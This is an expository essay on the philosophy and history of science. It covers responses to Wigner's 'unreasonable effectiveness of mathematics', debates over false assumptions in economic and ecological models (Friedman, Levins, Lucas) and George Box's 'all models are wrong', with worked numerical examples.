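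Wigner's main examples also count against giving up the search for laws. Newton's law proved far more accurate than the observations behind it, and quantum mechanics worked for an atom to which Heisenberg's original rules did not apply. Both succeeded on new kinds of cases without new parameters, which nobody has achieved with epicycles. Because the laws are conditional statements, they also apply to situations people set up on purpose, so physicists can design a reactor before anyone has built one.

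None of this shows that a complete theory exists. If Wigner's nightmare came true, physicists would keep several incompatible theories and use each where it was known to work, much as engineers use models. He thought they might resign themselves to this or lose interest in the "ultimate truth".

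## Answers to Wigner: selection, history and the fields where mathematics works less well

Wigner never explained why the formulas physicists choose are so much more accurate than the observations they were based on. His strongest examples were Newton's law of gravity and the quantum calculation for helium. Many people have since tried to explain why mathematics suits physics, but most explain why physicists can find usable mathematics at all, and few say much about the extra accuracy.

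### Hamming's four explanations

Richard Hamming, an American mathematician who spent most of his career at Bell Laboratories, had encountered the puzzle in his own work. During the Second World War he ran calculations for the design of the atomic bomb on primitive relay computers. Nobody could check them with a small-scale experiment, yet the results agreed well with the first test explosion in New Mexico. His 1980 paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* offered four partial answers to a question he thought Wigner had evaded.

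Hamming's first answer was that people see what they look for. He borrowed a parable from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which fishermen examine their catch and conclude that the sea contains no fish below a certain size, although the net let the smaller ones through. Hamming thought several famous laws came from how people looked. He imagined Galileo supposing that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, then asking what happens when a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The pair could count as one heavier body, which would fall faster, or as two bodies, with the light one holding the other back. Since nobody can say when two bodies become one, all bodies must fall alike. Hamming also thought the inverse-square law of gravity almost unavoidable, since an influence that spreads evenly in three dimensions thins out over a sphere of area 4πr².

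His best example is the first digits of physical constants. About 60 per cent of the constants begin with 1, 2 or 3, though these are only three of the nine possible digits. If the distribution of values is the same in any units, the share beginning with the digit d must be log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which gives log₁₀ 4, or 0.60, for 1, 2 and 3 together. The pattern comes mostly from how people write numbers.

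The argument about falling bodies is weaker. In an electric field, bodies with different ratios of charge to mass accelerate at different rates. Two of them tied together accelerate at a rate in between, without contradiction. Gravity could have behaved like that, and only experiment could show that it doesn't. Geometry doesn't settle the inverse-square law either. If gravity weakened with the power 2.00000016 of the distance instead of 2, Mercury's orbit would turn by the unexplained 43 arcseconds a century. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed such an exponent in 1894, and calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled it out.

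Hamming made a similar claim about the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. A theorem about waves states that the spread of a wave in space, Δx, and the spread of its wavenumbers, Δk (the wavenumber measures how tightly the crests are packed), satisfy

Δx·Δk ≥ 1/2.

Hamming was right that the Fourier inequality Δx·Δk ≥ 1/2 is pure mathematics. But deriving the uncertainty principle, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, also requires the relation p = ħk for an electron's momentum. That relation is a discovery about electrons, and the inequality does not imply it.

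Hamming's second answer was that people choose the mathematics to fit the problem. When single numbers did not work for forces, physicists turned to vectors and later to tensors. Most of the arithmetic in his book on coding uses the rule 1 + 1 = 0. This freedom to choose explains why physicists can nearly always find some mathematics for the cases in front of them, as Ptolemy could. It does not explain why matrix mechanics worked for helium, because physicists had already settled on the matrices when they tried them on that atom.

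Third, science answers few of the questions people care about and, in Hamming's view, has contributed nothing on truth, beauty or justice. Fourth, evolution may have favoured minds that model the world well. Hamming doubted that this could explain much, because modern science is about 400 years old, or at most 20 generations, and even 4,000 years would be only 200 generations, too few for small chance variations to have much effect. He also noted that people think badly about things much larger or smaller than themselves, the scales at which physics has been most accurate.

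Hamming concluded that all his explanations added together were not enough.

### Forgotten failures and convenient problems

The most common reply to Wigner develops Hamming's second and third points. People remember the formulas that worked and forget the rest, and scientists pick problems their mathematics can handle.

Some mathematical rules have failed and been forgotten. In the eighteenth century the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun. With the Earth's distance as 1, the distances are 0.4 for Mercury and then 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule matched the six known planets to about 5 per cent. It then did well on new cases. Uranus lies at 19.2 against a predicted 19.6, and in 1801 astronomers found the asteroid Ceres at about 2.8, a position in the rule's sequence that no known planet filled. But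 the rule failed for Neptune, which lies at 30.1 rather than the predicted 38.8. If Neptune had fitted, essays like Wigner's might now cite the rule alongside Newton's law.

Physicists also favour convenient problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Newton's theory gives a neat formula for the motion of two bodies but no general one for three, and that a pendulum hung from another pendulum soon becomes unpredictable. It counts these cases as failures of mathematics. That seems too harsh a judgment of the three-body problem, because astronomers can solve the equations step by step on a computer and forecast eclipses years ahead to within seconds. For the double pendulum, the equations are good, but tiny errors in the starting position grow until the forecast is useless.

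Selection explains much of why the list of successes is long and looks so clean. It does much less to explain their precision, as a rough calculation with Newton's law of gravity shows. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a falling stone. Changing the exponent in the law from 2 to 2 + δ therefore changes the predicted ratio of the two accelerations by a factor of 60^δ. This stays within 4 per cent, the accuracy of Newton's own check, as long as δ is smaller than about 0.01, so his evidence allowed any exponent from about 1.99 to 2.01. An exponent picked at random from this range would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of also passing a test accurate to one part in a million. A fluke would be even less likely to match helium's energy to one part in ten million. Physicists have forgotten many theories, but surely not the millions that selection would need to produce such a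 match by chance.

Newton chose the exponent 2 because it was the simple number in the range, and it turned out to be right to many more digits. Selection can't explain that accuracy. In a world with messy laws, physicists who preferred simple formulas would have found formulas that worked roughly and then failed under better measurement, as the Titius-Bode rule did.

### Guessing by analogy

Mark Steiner, in *The Applicability of Mathematics as a Philosophical Problem* (1998), drew a much bolder conclusion from the success of such choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his argument that by the early twentieth century physicists could neither deduce the laws of the atom from the old laws nor observe atoms directly, so they had to guess. They guessed by mathematical analogy, since a blind guess among infinitely many possible laws had almost no chance of being right.

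One of Steiner's main cases is the recipe known as quantization. The classical energy of a particle moving along a line is E = p²/2m + V(x), where V is the energy due to its position. Now replace E by the instruction "multiply by iħ and differentiate with respect to time", replace p by "multiply by −iħ and differentiate with respect to x", and apply both sides to a wave ψ. The result is

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x² + Vψ,

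which is the equation Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Classical physics offers no reason to turn a number into an instruction to differentiate. Yet the equation gives the right energies for hydrogen, and the same recipe applied to two electrons and a nucleus gives helium.

Steiner thought that people make mathematical concepts to suit their own tastes, so he concluded from the success of this method that the universe is in some way fitted to human minds. He therefore rejected naturalism, the view that nature is indifferent to human purposes.

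The recipe's record was less miraculous than this suggests. Schrödinger first tried it on the relativistic formula for energy, E² = p²c² + m²c⁴, and got the wrong fine splitting of hydrogen's lines. Any law of atoms also had to agree with Newton's mechanics for large objects, so it was reasonable to start from Newtonian formulas, and we can explain why that helped without assuming that nature happens to suit our mathematics. But this constraint doesn't single out Schrödinger's equation, because one could add many terms to it that are negligible for large objects but matter inside an atom. Physicists left them out because the equation was simpler without them, and for helium the simpler equation was very nearly right.

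### Did mathematics and physics grow up together?

The British historian of mathematics Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought that Wigner had neglected history. In *Solving Wigner's mystery* (2008) he argued that mathematicians developed much of their subject in response to problems in the sciences, and that scientists build new theories by analogy with older ones that worked. Because the two subjects shaped each other, the fit between them is not very mysterious. Newton, for example, needed calculus to describe motion, and Joseph Fourier developed his series while studying the flow of heat.

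Mathematics developed long before scientists used it is harder to explain. Apollonius studied the properties of ellipses some eighteen centuries before Kepler used them. Riemann developed his geometry of curved spaces about sixty years before Einstein used it for gravity, and algebraists were using complex numbers long before quantum mechanics.

Klainerman (2022), in *Reflections on an Essay by Wigner*, offers a way to deal with these cases. Klainerman, a mathematician, disputes Wigner's premise that people invent advanced mathematical concepts. On this account they discover them, by extending arithmetic to solve more equations while keeping its basic rules. Fractions arose this way, and so did complex numbers, which appear in the sixteenth-century formula for cubic equations even when the solutions are ordinary numbers. For x³ = 15x + 4, the formula gives

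x = ∛(2 + 11i) + ∛(2 − 11i) = (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4.

Algebraists thus came across the square root of −1 while working on a problem about ordinary numbers, rather than inventing it for its beauty. Klainerman similarly traces calculus, differential equations and the mathematics of curved spaces back to numbers and shapes. Physics also starts from numbers and shapes, and adds time and measurable quantities such as weight. So it may not be surprising that physicists find what they need in mathematics that developed from the same starting point.

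This weakens Wigner's claim that the match between the two subjects is a coincidence of taste. It doesn't explain why particular laws are accurate, because mathematicians can consistently describe many kinds of space and time, only one of which can be ours. Klainerman doubts that anyone will find a fully rational explanation of the match.

### Economics and biology

Other critics complain that Wigner's puzzle hardly arises outside physics. Velupillai (2004), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in Economics*, makes the case against general equilibrium theory, which concerns prices at which supply meets demand in every market at once. In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that such prices exist under certain assumptions. The textbook version of the proof takes a list of prices p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 and lets zᵢ be the amount by which demand for good i exceeds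 supply. A rule then raises the price of every good in short supply and rescales the list:

new pᵢ = (pᵢ + max(0, zᵢ)) / (1 + Σ max(0, zⱼ)).

A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. Because people can spend only what they have, no good is in short supply at those prices.

Brouwer's original proof, however, shows only that the absence of a fixed point would lead to a contradiction. It gives no method for finding one, and Brouwer later rejected proofs of this kind. Economists led by Herbert Scarf devised ways to calculate equilibrium prices, and governments use the resulting models to assess policies. Velupillai argues that these methods still require picking a convergent sequence out of an endless list of approximations, which nobody can do in general. Real prices also come in whole numbers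 of cents, and no general procedure can decide whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers.

"Ineffective" here has a technical meaning: the mathematics provides no method of calculation. Velupillai's objection seems sound in principle, though an economist who needs prices that nearly balance supply and demand can usually compute them. The comparison with physics points to a plainer failing. General equilibrium theory has no counterpart to the energy of helium, a measured quantity that it predicts to many digits without fitting. (Economists have a separate defence of models with false assumptions, which is to judge them by their forecasts.)

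People often quote a remark, attributed to the mathematician Israel Gelfand, that the only thing more unreasonable than the effectiveness of mathematics in physics is its ineffectiveness in biology. Velupillai recounts that the molecular biologist Arthur Lesk, unaware of Gelfand's remark, proposed a talk in 1998 on the "unreasonable ineffectiveness" of mathematics in molecular biology. The organisers persuaded him to change the word to "effectiveness", but this did not change what he said. Lesk complained that biology lacks the "magnificent compression" of physics, in which a few principles predict many observations precisely.

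Proteins show what he meant. Human haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has two kinds of chain. One is 141 amino acids long, and the horse's version has the same length but differs at about 18 places. Biologists can line up the two sequences and count the differences, but no law determines which places differ, because that depends on accidental mutations and on which animals survived. Lesk reported that a famous physicist had dismissed his work as archaeology.

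Wigner's division between laws and initial conditions partly explains why mathematics works less well in biology and economics, where researchers often want to know about the accidents that physicists leave to the initial conditions. This limits Wigner's claim but leaves intact his examples, which all came from physics even though his title refers to the natural sciences. It also affects the choice between models and theories, because where history has decided most of the details, there may be no short theory for a model to replace.

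### Why are the rules short?

The best recent reply, *Computational Platonism* (2025), takes up this idea of compression. It argues that mathematicians and physicists both select what a short rule can describe. Its example from mathematics is a law that Carl Friedrich Gauss found for prime numbers, which states that the number of primes below x is roughly the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. For x = one million, the integral is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. Physicists likewise built the celebrated core of their subject from phenomena that short rules can describe. This reduces Wigner's puzzle to the question of why the rules of our universe are short. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) argues similarly that both subjects catalogue patterns which stay the same under change, so we should expect them to match. That explains why the two subjects share a vocabulary, but it does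 little to explain why mathematics describes physics so accurately.

The argument from short rules explains accuracy better. If nature's rules are short, there are few candidates, and one that fits rough data has a good chance of being the rule itself. For example, 2 is the only whole number between 1.99 and 2.01, so when Newton chose it as the exponent in his law of gravitation, he had the value to more digits than his data could establish.

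However, this assumes that the rules are short. Newton's law is also only an approximation, and a short ultimate rule need not have short approximations that are as accurate. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that such approximations may exist because of the separation of scales, meaning that what happens at very small sizes hardly affects what happens at large ones.

The existence of physicists also cannot explain why the laws of physics are short. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Physics in Biology* (2026), the laws must meet two conflicting requirements. People can discover them only if they are simple, with few constants, but life seems to need enough constants to allow for all the physical conditions it depends on. The fact that the actual laws meet both requirements also needs explaining.

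The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy narrows Wigner's question to why mathematics works so well in the most fundamental theories of physics. Nobody has derived the answer from more basic principles. When physicists trust a simple law well beyond the range where they have tested it, they are relying on a pattern that has held many times for reasons they do not fully know.

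## False assumptions in economics and ecology, 1953 to 1976: Friedman, Levins and Lucas

Models in economics and ecology contain assumptions that everybody knows to be false, such as firms that know exactly how buyers will respond to every price, or predators that never get full. Economists and ecologists also lack the record that physicists can point to, of many simple laws that held up beyond the range in which they had been tested. Between 1953 and 1976 the economists Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas and the ecologist Richard Levins wrote papers on when to trust such models, and people outside physics still argue largely in their terms.

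### Friedman: judge a theory by its predictions

Economists usually assume that a firm maximises its profits, which means expanding output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. In the 1930s and 1940s researchers asked businessmen how they set prices, and many said that they worked from average cost. Critics concluded that the theory was false. Milton Friedman thought this was the wrong test, and argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the only relevant one is whether a theory's predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand.

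Friedman's simplest example is the formula s = ½gt², which gives the distance s that a body falls in t seconds in a vacuum, with g about 32 feet per second per second. Anyone who uses it for a ball dropped from a roof treats the ball as if it fell in a vacuum, although the air presses on it at 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman called it foolish to ask, by itself, whether 15 is close enough to zero, since the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch. The only way to judge the formula is to compare it with actual falls. It works for the ball and fails badly for a feather. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, though the air is thinner there. The formula gives 25 seconds for the first 10,000 feet, but a baseball would take about twice as long because it soon stops gaining speed.

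Friedman then proposed that the leaves on a tree arrange themselves as if each one sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they are usually denser on a tree's south side, and that this difference is smaller on the northern slope of a hill. Similarly, one could predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he calculates the angles from complicated formulas. Expert players don't make these calculations, but they wouldn't be experts unless they somehow got the same result.

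Friedman argued that firms, in the same way, behave as if they maximised profits, because a firm that strays far from what is profitable, whether from habit or by chance, loses money and eventually closes. He compared asking businessmen about their methods to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He also held that important theories must have unrealistic assumptions, because a theory that explains a lot with few assumptions has to leave most things out.

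Friedman judged theories by their predictions but offered surprisingly few himself. He said the evidence for profit maximisation was that the hypothesis had repeatedly survived in countless applications, and admitted that this was extremely hard to document.

Paul Samuelson, another leading American economist, attacked the argument in 1963 and nicknamed it the "F-twist". He argued that a theory implies its own assumptions, so if all its consequences are true, its assumptions are true as well. If only some of its consequences are true, economists should keep that part of the theory and drop the rest, rather than count the false part as a virtue. The logic is sound, but Friedman's answer was that a theory has to be right only about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain.

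That answer works only if people know in advance which predictions they will need. Suppose somebody fells the tree next door in August. If the leaves could move at once, they would crowd over to the newly lit side the same day, but that side fills in only as the tree grows new leaves. The false assumption works for forecasts of ordinary trees but leads to wrong ones once someone changes the surroundings. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Hausman similarly compared Friedman to a man who buys a used car after a test drive and sees no need to look under the bonnet. The test drive shows how the car runs on the roads the buyer has tried, but he also wants to know how it will run on other roads and next winter.

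In a 1981 paper the philosopher Alan Musgrave showed that "assume there is no air resistance" can be three different claims:

- It may mean that the air has no noticeable effect on this ball. Musgrave called this a negligibility assumption. It is not unrealistic at all, since it is a true statement about the ball (and a false one about a feather).
- It may mean that the formula applies only where there is almost no air. This is a domain assumption, and the less realistic it is, the fewer cases the formula covers, which is the reverse of what Friedman said about important theories.
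- It may mean that the physicist will leave out the air for now and put it in later. This is a heuristic assumption, and it makes little sense to test the predictions until the later step. Newton's planet attracted only by the Sun was an assumption of this kind.

Musgrave thought economists often shift from one claim to another when a prediction fails. His division between these claims seems to me the most useful result of the dispute, because it turns a quarrel about realism into a question people can check, which is whether the neglected factor matters in a given case.

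Friedman wanted economics to predict the consequences of "any change in circumstances", including interventions such as a minimum wage. But the past record of a firm or a model consists mostly of familiar cases. Friedman conceded that a hypothesis that succeeds for one purpose may not succeed for another, and that the first success gives only some extra confidence in the second, though it is hard to say how much.

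### Levins: three things no model can have at once

Friedman was defending a general theory that economists already had, but population biologists had none. They knew that species eat one another and compete, that individuals differ in age, health and genes, and that populations evolve while the environment changes. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, guessed that a faithful model of all this would take perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the day could not solve the equations, and nobody would have understood the solution. Computers can now solve many such systems, but measuring the parameters and understanding the solution remain obstacles.

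Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few things that matter to one population in the short term and got precise forecasts for it. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations with exact results, ignored factors such as time lags, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, so they predicted comparisons, such as those between tropical and temperate species, rather than numbers.

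Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that a modeller can sometimes gain on several counts together. Take the growth of a population of size N,

dN/dt = rN, and compare it with dN/dt = rN + αN².

The new term allows for crowding. The second equation covers every case the first does, because α may be zero. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a poor model can of course improve in every way, but that his claim was about good models, where a large gain in one quality requires some loss in another. He also denied that zero is just another value of α. When α is zero the population grows forever, but with any negative α, however small, it levels off at −r/α. A biologist who includes the term has to look for crowding.

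Because of Levins's trade-off, a model can replace a theory for some purposes but not others. A fishery model that forecasts next year's stock works for familiar cases but is useless for another species. A graph that shows why uncertain climates favour species that tolerate a wide range of conditions is useful for explanation and for new kinds of case, but it can't be used to set a catch limit.

### Truth from "independent lies"

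A modeller who uses a simplified model never quite knows whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all lead to a similar result, he called it a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." (George Box had already used "robust" in statistics for tests that still work when their assumptions are somewhat false.)

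Levins's main example was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. To see why, suppose that wet and dry years alternate. A specialist population doubles in a wet year and shrinks to 0.2 times its size in a dry one, while a generalist population stays the same size in both. The specialist has the higher average growth factor, 1.1 against 1. But growth multiplies from year to year, so after one wet and one dry year the specialist population is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times its starting size, while the generalist population is unchanged. Levins reached the same conclusion from a model with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that followed a single gene with two variants.

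Levins also gave an example of a fragile result, that populations able to grow faster end up smaller on average. It follows from the standard equation dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the environment can support, because a high r speeds up the decline when x is above K. Adding a steady loss to predators, −px, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the population is 500 when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5.

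Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, worked through a better-known case. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators, with

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP.

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into young. The populations rise and fall forever, with averages of V = m/(ab) for the prey and P = r/a for the predators. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10. Suppose a farmer then sprays a pesticide that kills both species at a rate of 0.2, which lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The average number of predators falls to 8, and the average number of prey, the pest the farmer wanted to get rid of, rises to 14.

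The effect of spraying does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that prey would multiply without limit if nothing ate them. If the environment can support only 50 prey, spraying still raises the prey from 10 to 14 and lowers the predators from 8 to about 5.8. The endless cycles disappear under this limit, so they were not robust. Weisberg reports that the relative number of prey also rises in a model whose predators can eat only so much.

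The Drude and Sommerfeld models of metals fit the same pattern. They describe electrons' behavior differently but share the assumption that makes the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity the same for every metal.

### Is agreement among false models evidence?

Orzack and Sober disputed that agreement among models shows a result to be true. If at least one model in a set is known to be true, whatever they all imply must be true. But modellers rarely know this, and without it agreement proves nothing, since false models can agree on a false result. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks their deeper objection concerns Levins's word "independent". Models of the same thing share many assumptions, and they may agree because of a shared mistake. The seven ways of calculating orbits that Newton knew in 1680 also agreed, but all of them used an ellipse and were made to match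 the same planets, so their agreement was little evidence of which was right.

Levins replied by separating each model into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V₁, V₂ and so on, which differs from model to model. Suppose that C implies the result R when combined with each of the variable parts. If those parts cover every possibility, C alone implies R. If they cover only a wide range, we can be fairly confident that C usually implies R. Biologists use observation to choose the core and to test what follows from it.

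This seems right, but it is a more modest claim than the slogan about lies. Agreement among the models shows that if the core holds, the result follows. It gives no evidence that the core holds in any particular field or forest, which researchers have to check separately. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, report a general consensus that robustness alone does not confirm a result. It can raise confidence when there is separate evidence for the core, because it shows that the result does not depend on one particular false assumption. Dethier disagrees in *The Unity of Robustness*, arguing that agreement among models can confirm a result just as agreement among experiments does.

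Robustness analysis therefore mainly helps with explanation, because it identifies the part of a model that produces the result. It also helps with interventions, at least in predicting the direction of their effects, as in the pesticide case.

### Lucas: a fitted relation can fail when policy relies on it

Unlike insects, which do not change their habits when a farmer plans to spray, people respond to plans, and the best-known criticism of fitted models in economics starts from this fact.

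In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a curve showing that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. By the 1960s the large statistical models of national economies contained similar relations, and many economists took them to mean that a government could get more jobs and output by accepting more inflation. Samuelson, the critic of false assumptions, had helped bring the curve into policy debates. Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that this trade-off would not last. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explained why the models could not have shown this, however well they forecast.

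In his account, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. When their price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or everything is getting dearer. They guess that it is a bit of both and produce somewhat more. Only inflation that people did not expect can fool them in this way, so a simple version is

output (% above normal) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

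Suppose that inflation has wobbled around 2% for twenty years and that everybody expects 2%. An economist who plots output against inflation will find the line

output = 0.5 × inflation − 1,

and it will fit the data and forecast next year perfectly well. The line promises that 6% inflation will raise output by 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2%. The government tries it.

| Inflation | Expected inflation | Output, % above normal |
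|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 6% | 2% | 2 |
| 6% | 4% | 1 |
| 6% | 6% | 0 |
| 2% | 6% | −2 |

Raising inflation from 2% to 6% brings a real gain at first, but the gain shrinks as people come to expect higher inflation. Once they expect 6%, the gain is gone and inflation is still 6%. Returning to 2% then causes a slump until expectations fall again.

The fitted line fails because its −1 stands for half of expected inflation, which the policy changes. Better statistics would not have helped, because expected inflation never changed in the old data. Kepler's constant k similarly depends on the mass of the Sun, but this caused no errors as long as k was used only for bodies orbiting the Sun.

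The 0.5 can change too, because in Lucas's model it depends on how much of the variation in prices comes from general inflation. Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² the variance of individual prices around the general level. The slope is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²). If the two variances are equal, this fraction is one half. If a policy makes inflation more erratic and triples σ², the fraction falls to a quarter, because sellers learn that a rise in their own price usually reflects general inflation.

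Lucas also looked at a tax credit that the US government used to encourage firms to buy equipment. For this policy, unlike for inflation, the fitted models probably underestimated the effect. Take a machine that costs $1, loses 15% of its value in a year and ties up money that costs 14% a year. Using it for a year costs 29 cents (ignoring the tax on profits). A permanent credit of 10 cents lowers both the price of new machines and the resale value of old ones by 10%, so the yearly cost falls by 2.9 cents. If everybody knows that the credit will end next year, the firm buys for 90 cents and next year owns a machine worth 85 cents. The yearly cost then falls by 11.4 cents, about four times as much, which gives the firm a strong reason to buy before the credit ends. For a credit that lasts one year on average and then stays off for five, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard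 estimate, which was based on the assumption that firms took every change to be permanent.

Lucas accepted that the big models forecast well over short periods. He noted that forecasters kept them accurate by refitting them often and by shifting the constants whenever recent forecasts had missed on one side. This is sensible if the parameters drift, but a model that needs such adjustments gives no reason to trust its simulation of an untried policy. Success in short-term forecasting, he wrote, is "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

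Lucas's critique does not show that Friedman was wrong about unrealistic assumptions. In Lucas's own model, sellers trade a single good in many separate markets, which hardly describes any economy. He required a model to represent the things a policy will change, which here meant people's expectations. Friedman could also say that the theory he and Phelps used had predicted that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would vanish, and that events had confirmed this. Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5% in 1969 to 8.5% in 1975, while inflation rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. The evidence is not conclusive, because the price of oil roughly quadrupled in between, and many economists blamed that increase.

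### Did models of people's choices escape the problem?

Lucas proposed modeling the choices behind the fitted curves. Tastes and technology should stay the same when policy changes, so economists could use them to work out how people would respond to a new policy. But he argued that people's responses are predictable only if the policy is a settled rule that they understand, so even future models could not forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

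An early fix kept the existing models and changed only how they treated expectations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this with versions of two American models, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model, to simulate different rates of growth in the money supply. From the 1980s, economists built new models of households and firms that plan ahead, and central banks now use such models.

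These models do better than the old ones in principle, but their supposedly fixed parameters can change too. Many of them assume that a constant share of firms, say a quarter, can change their prices in any three months. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let the parameters of such a model vary over time and found that the ones for price-setting moved with inflation in the United States. This makes sense, since a firm can't easily leave its prices alone for a year while other prices rise by 10%. But it means that a policy that raises inflation will also change the parameters, which is the problem Lucas described. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some forward-looking models were less stable across changes in monetary policy than older models that ignored expectations of the future.

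Using simulated economies, Jesper Lindé found in 2001 that a change of policy could shift fitted relations substantially, but that a standard statistical test often failed to detect the shift in data series of realistic length. So a test that finds no shift is weak evidence that a relation is safe to use.

Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that Lucas's own method is open to his criticism. The method compares one permanent policy rule with another. But if governments do change their rules, sensible people's behaviour under the old rule will already reflect some chance of the new one. In the example above, people who had seen governments give in to inflation before would never have been sure of 2%.

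## George Box and "all models are wrong", 1976 to 1987

In 1976, the year Lucas published his critique, the British statistician George Box (1919–2013) wrote that all models are wrong. Box worked in the dyestuffs division of Imperial Chemical Industries in Manchester before moving to the United States, where he spent most of his career at the University of Wisconsin. Statisticians rely on assumptions that are almost always false, such as that measurement errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, that each error is independent of the last, and that effects are linear. Friedman had told economists that false assumptions didn't matter as long as the predictions were right. Box thought some false assumptions mattered a great deal, and most of his writing on the subject is about how to identify them.

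### How the sentence grew

Box (1976) used "all models are wrong" twice in *Aspects of scientific method*, a section of the paper *Science and Statistics*, each time to support a piece of advice. First, because adding detail will never make a model correct, scientists should look for an economical description. Second, because every model is wrong somewhere, they should be alert to what is "importantly wrong" and not worry about mice when there are tigers about. In the same pages, Box came close to the other half of the saying, that some models are useful. He wrote that there never was a normal distribution or a straight line in nature, but that a statistician who assumes them can often get results that match the real world well enough. The famous wording appeared about two years later.

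SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traced the complete sentence to a talk Box gave in April 1978 at a US Army workshop in North Carolina, where it was a section heading. The text of the talk was published in 1979. In 1987 Box and Norman Draper used the sentence again in a textbook on fitting curves and surfaces to experimental data, to defend the use of polynomials. In a blunter version earlier in the same book (some 350 pages earlier, according to Today in Science History), they remind readers that every model is wrong and tell them to ask "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". This version is the better guide to what Box was doing, because answering its question requires a number.

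### Why keep a model small?

In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, the published version of the workshop talk, Box (1979) gave reasons for parsimony, or using few parameters. One is that a model can always be elaborated further. Suppose a statistician has assumed normal errors. A critic objects that real errors include more extreme values than the normal curve allows, so the statistician adds a parameter for that. Then the errors may be lopsided, which takes another parameter, or each may depend on the one before, or on the two before. The critic could also question the choice of variables.

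The other reason is precision. Take n measurements, each with an error of variance σ², and fit a model with p parameters by least squares. The average variance of the fitted values is then

pσ²/n.

With 20 measurements, the fitted values of a straight line (p = 2) have an average variance of 0.1σ². The average variance rises to 0.5σ² for a curve with 10 parameters and to σ² for a curve with 20, which is no better than the raw measurements. The 20-parameter curve is like the astronomer's thirty circles fitted to thirty observations. The formula covers only random error. A model that is too simple also has a systematic error, which more measurements will not reduce.

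Box's own example concerns a stirred tank in a chemical works. An engineer wants to predict the concentration flowing out from the concentrations that flowed in. Knowing nothing of tanks, the engineer could give a separate weight to the latest inflow, the one before it, and so on back until the effect is negligible. An engineer who knows a little about mixing would reason that in each interval fresh feed replaces a fixed share of the contents, so the weights must shrink by a constant factor δ:

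output now = θ × (input now + δ × previous input + δ² × the one before + …) + error.

The model has two parameters to estimate, θ and δ. If a fifth of the tank turns over in each interval, δ is 0.8, and the first engineer needs 21 separate weights before the next one falls below 1 per cent of the first. Box valued parsimony for more than brevity. The short formula here comes from some physical theory, and he expected it to bring understanding as well as extra precision.

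### Sponsor, then critic

Since nobody can foresee every fault in a model, Box recommended an iterative process. The scientist proposes a tentative model, fits it, looks for faults, revises it and repeats these steps, collecting new data where that would help. While fitting the model, the analyst acts as its sponsor, assuming it is true and finding the best estimates under that assumption. The analyst then acts as its critic, supposing that it may be seriously faulty and examining the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted values. If the model has captured everything systematic, the residuals should look like pure noise, so any pattern in them is something the model missed.

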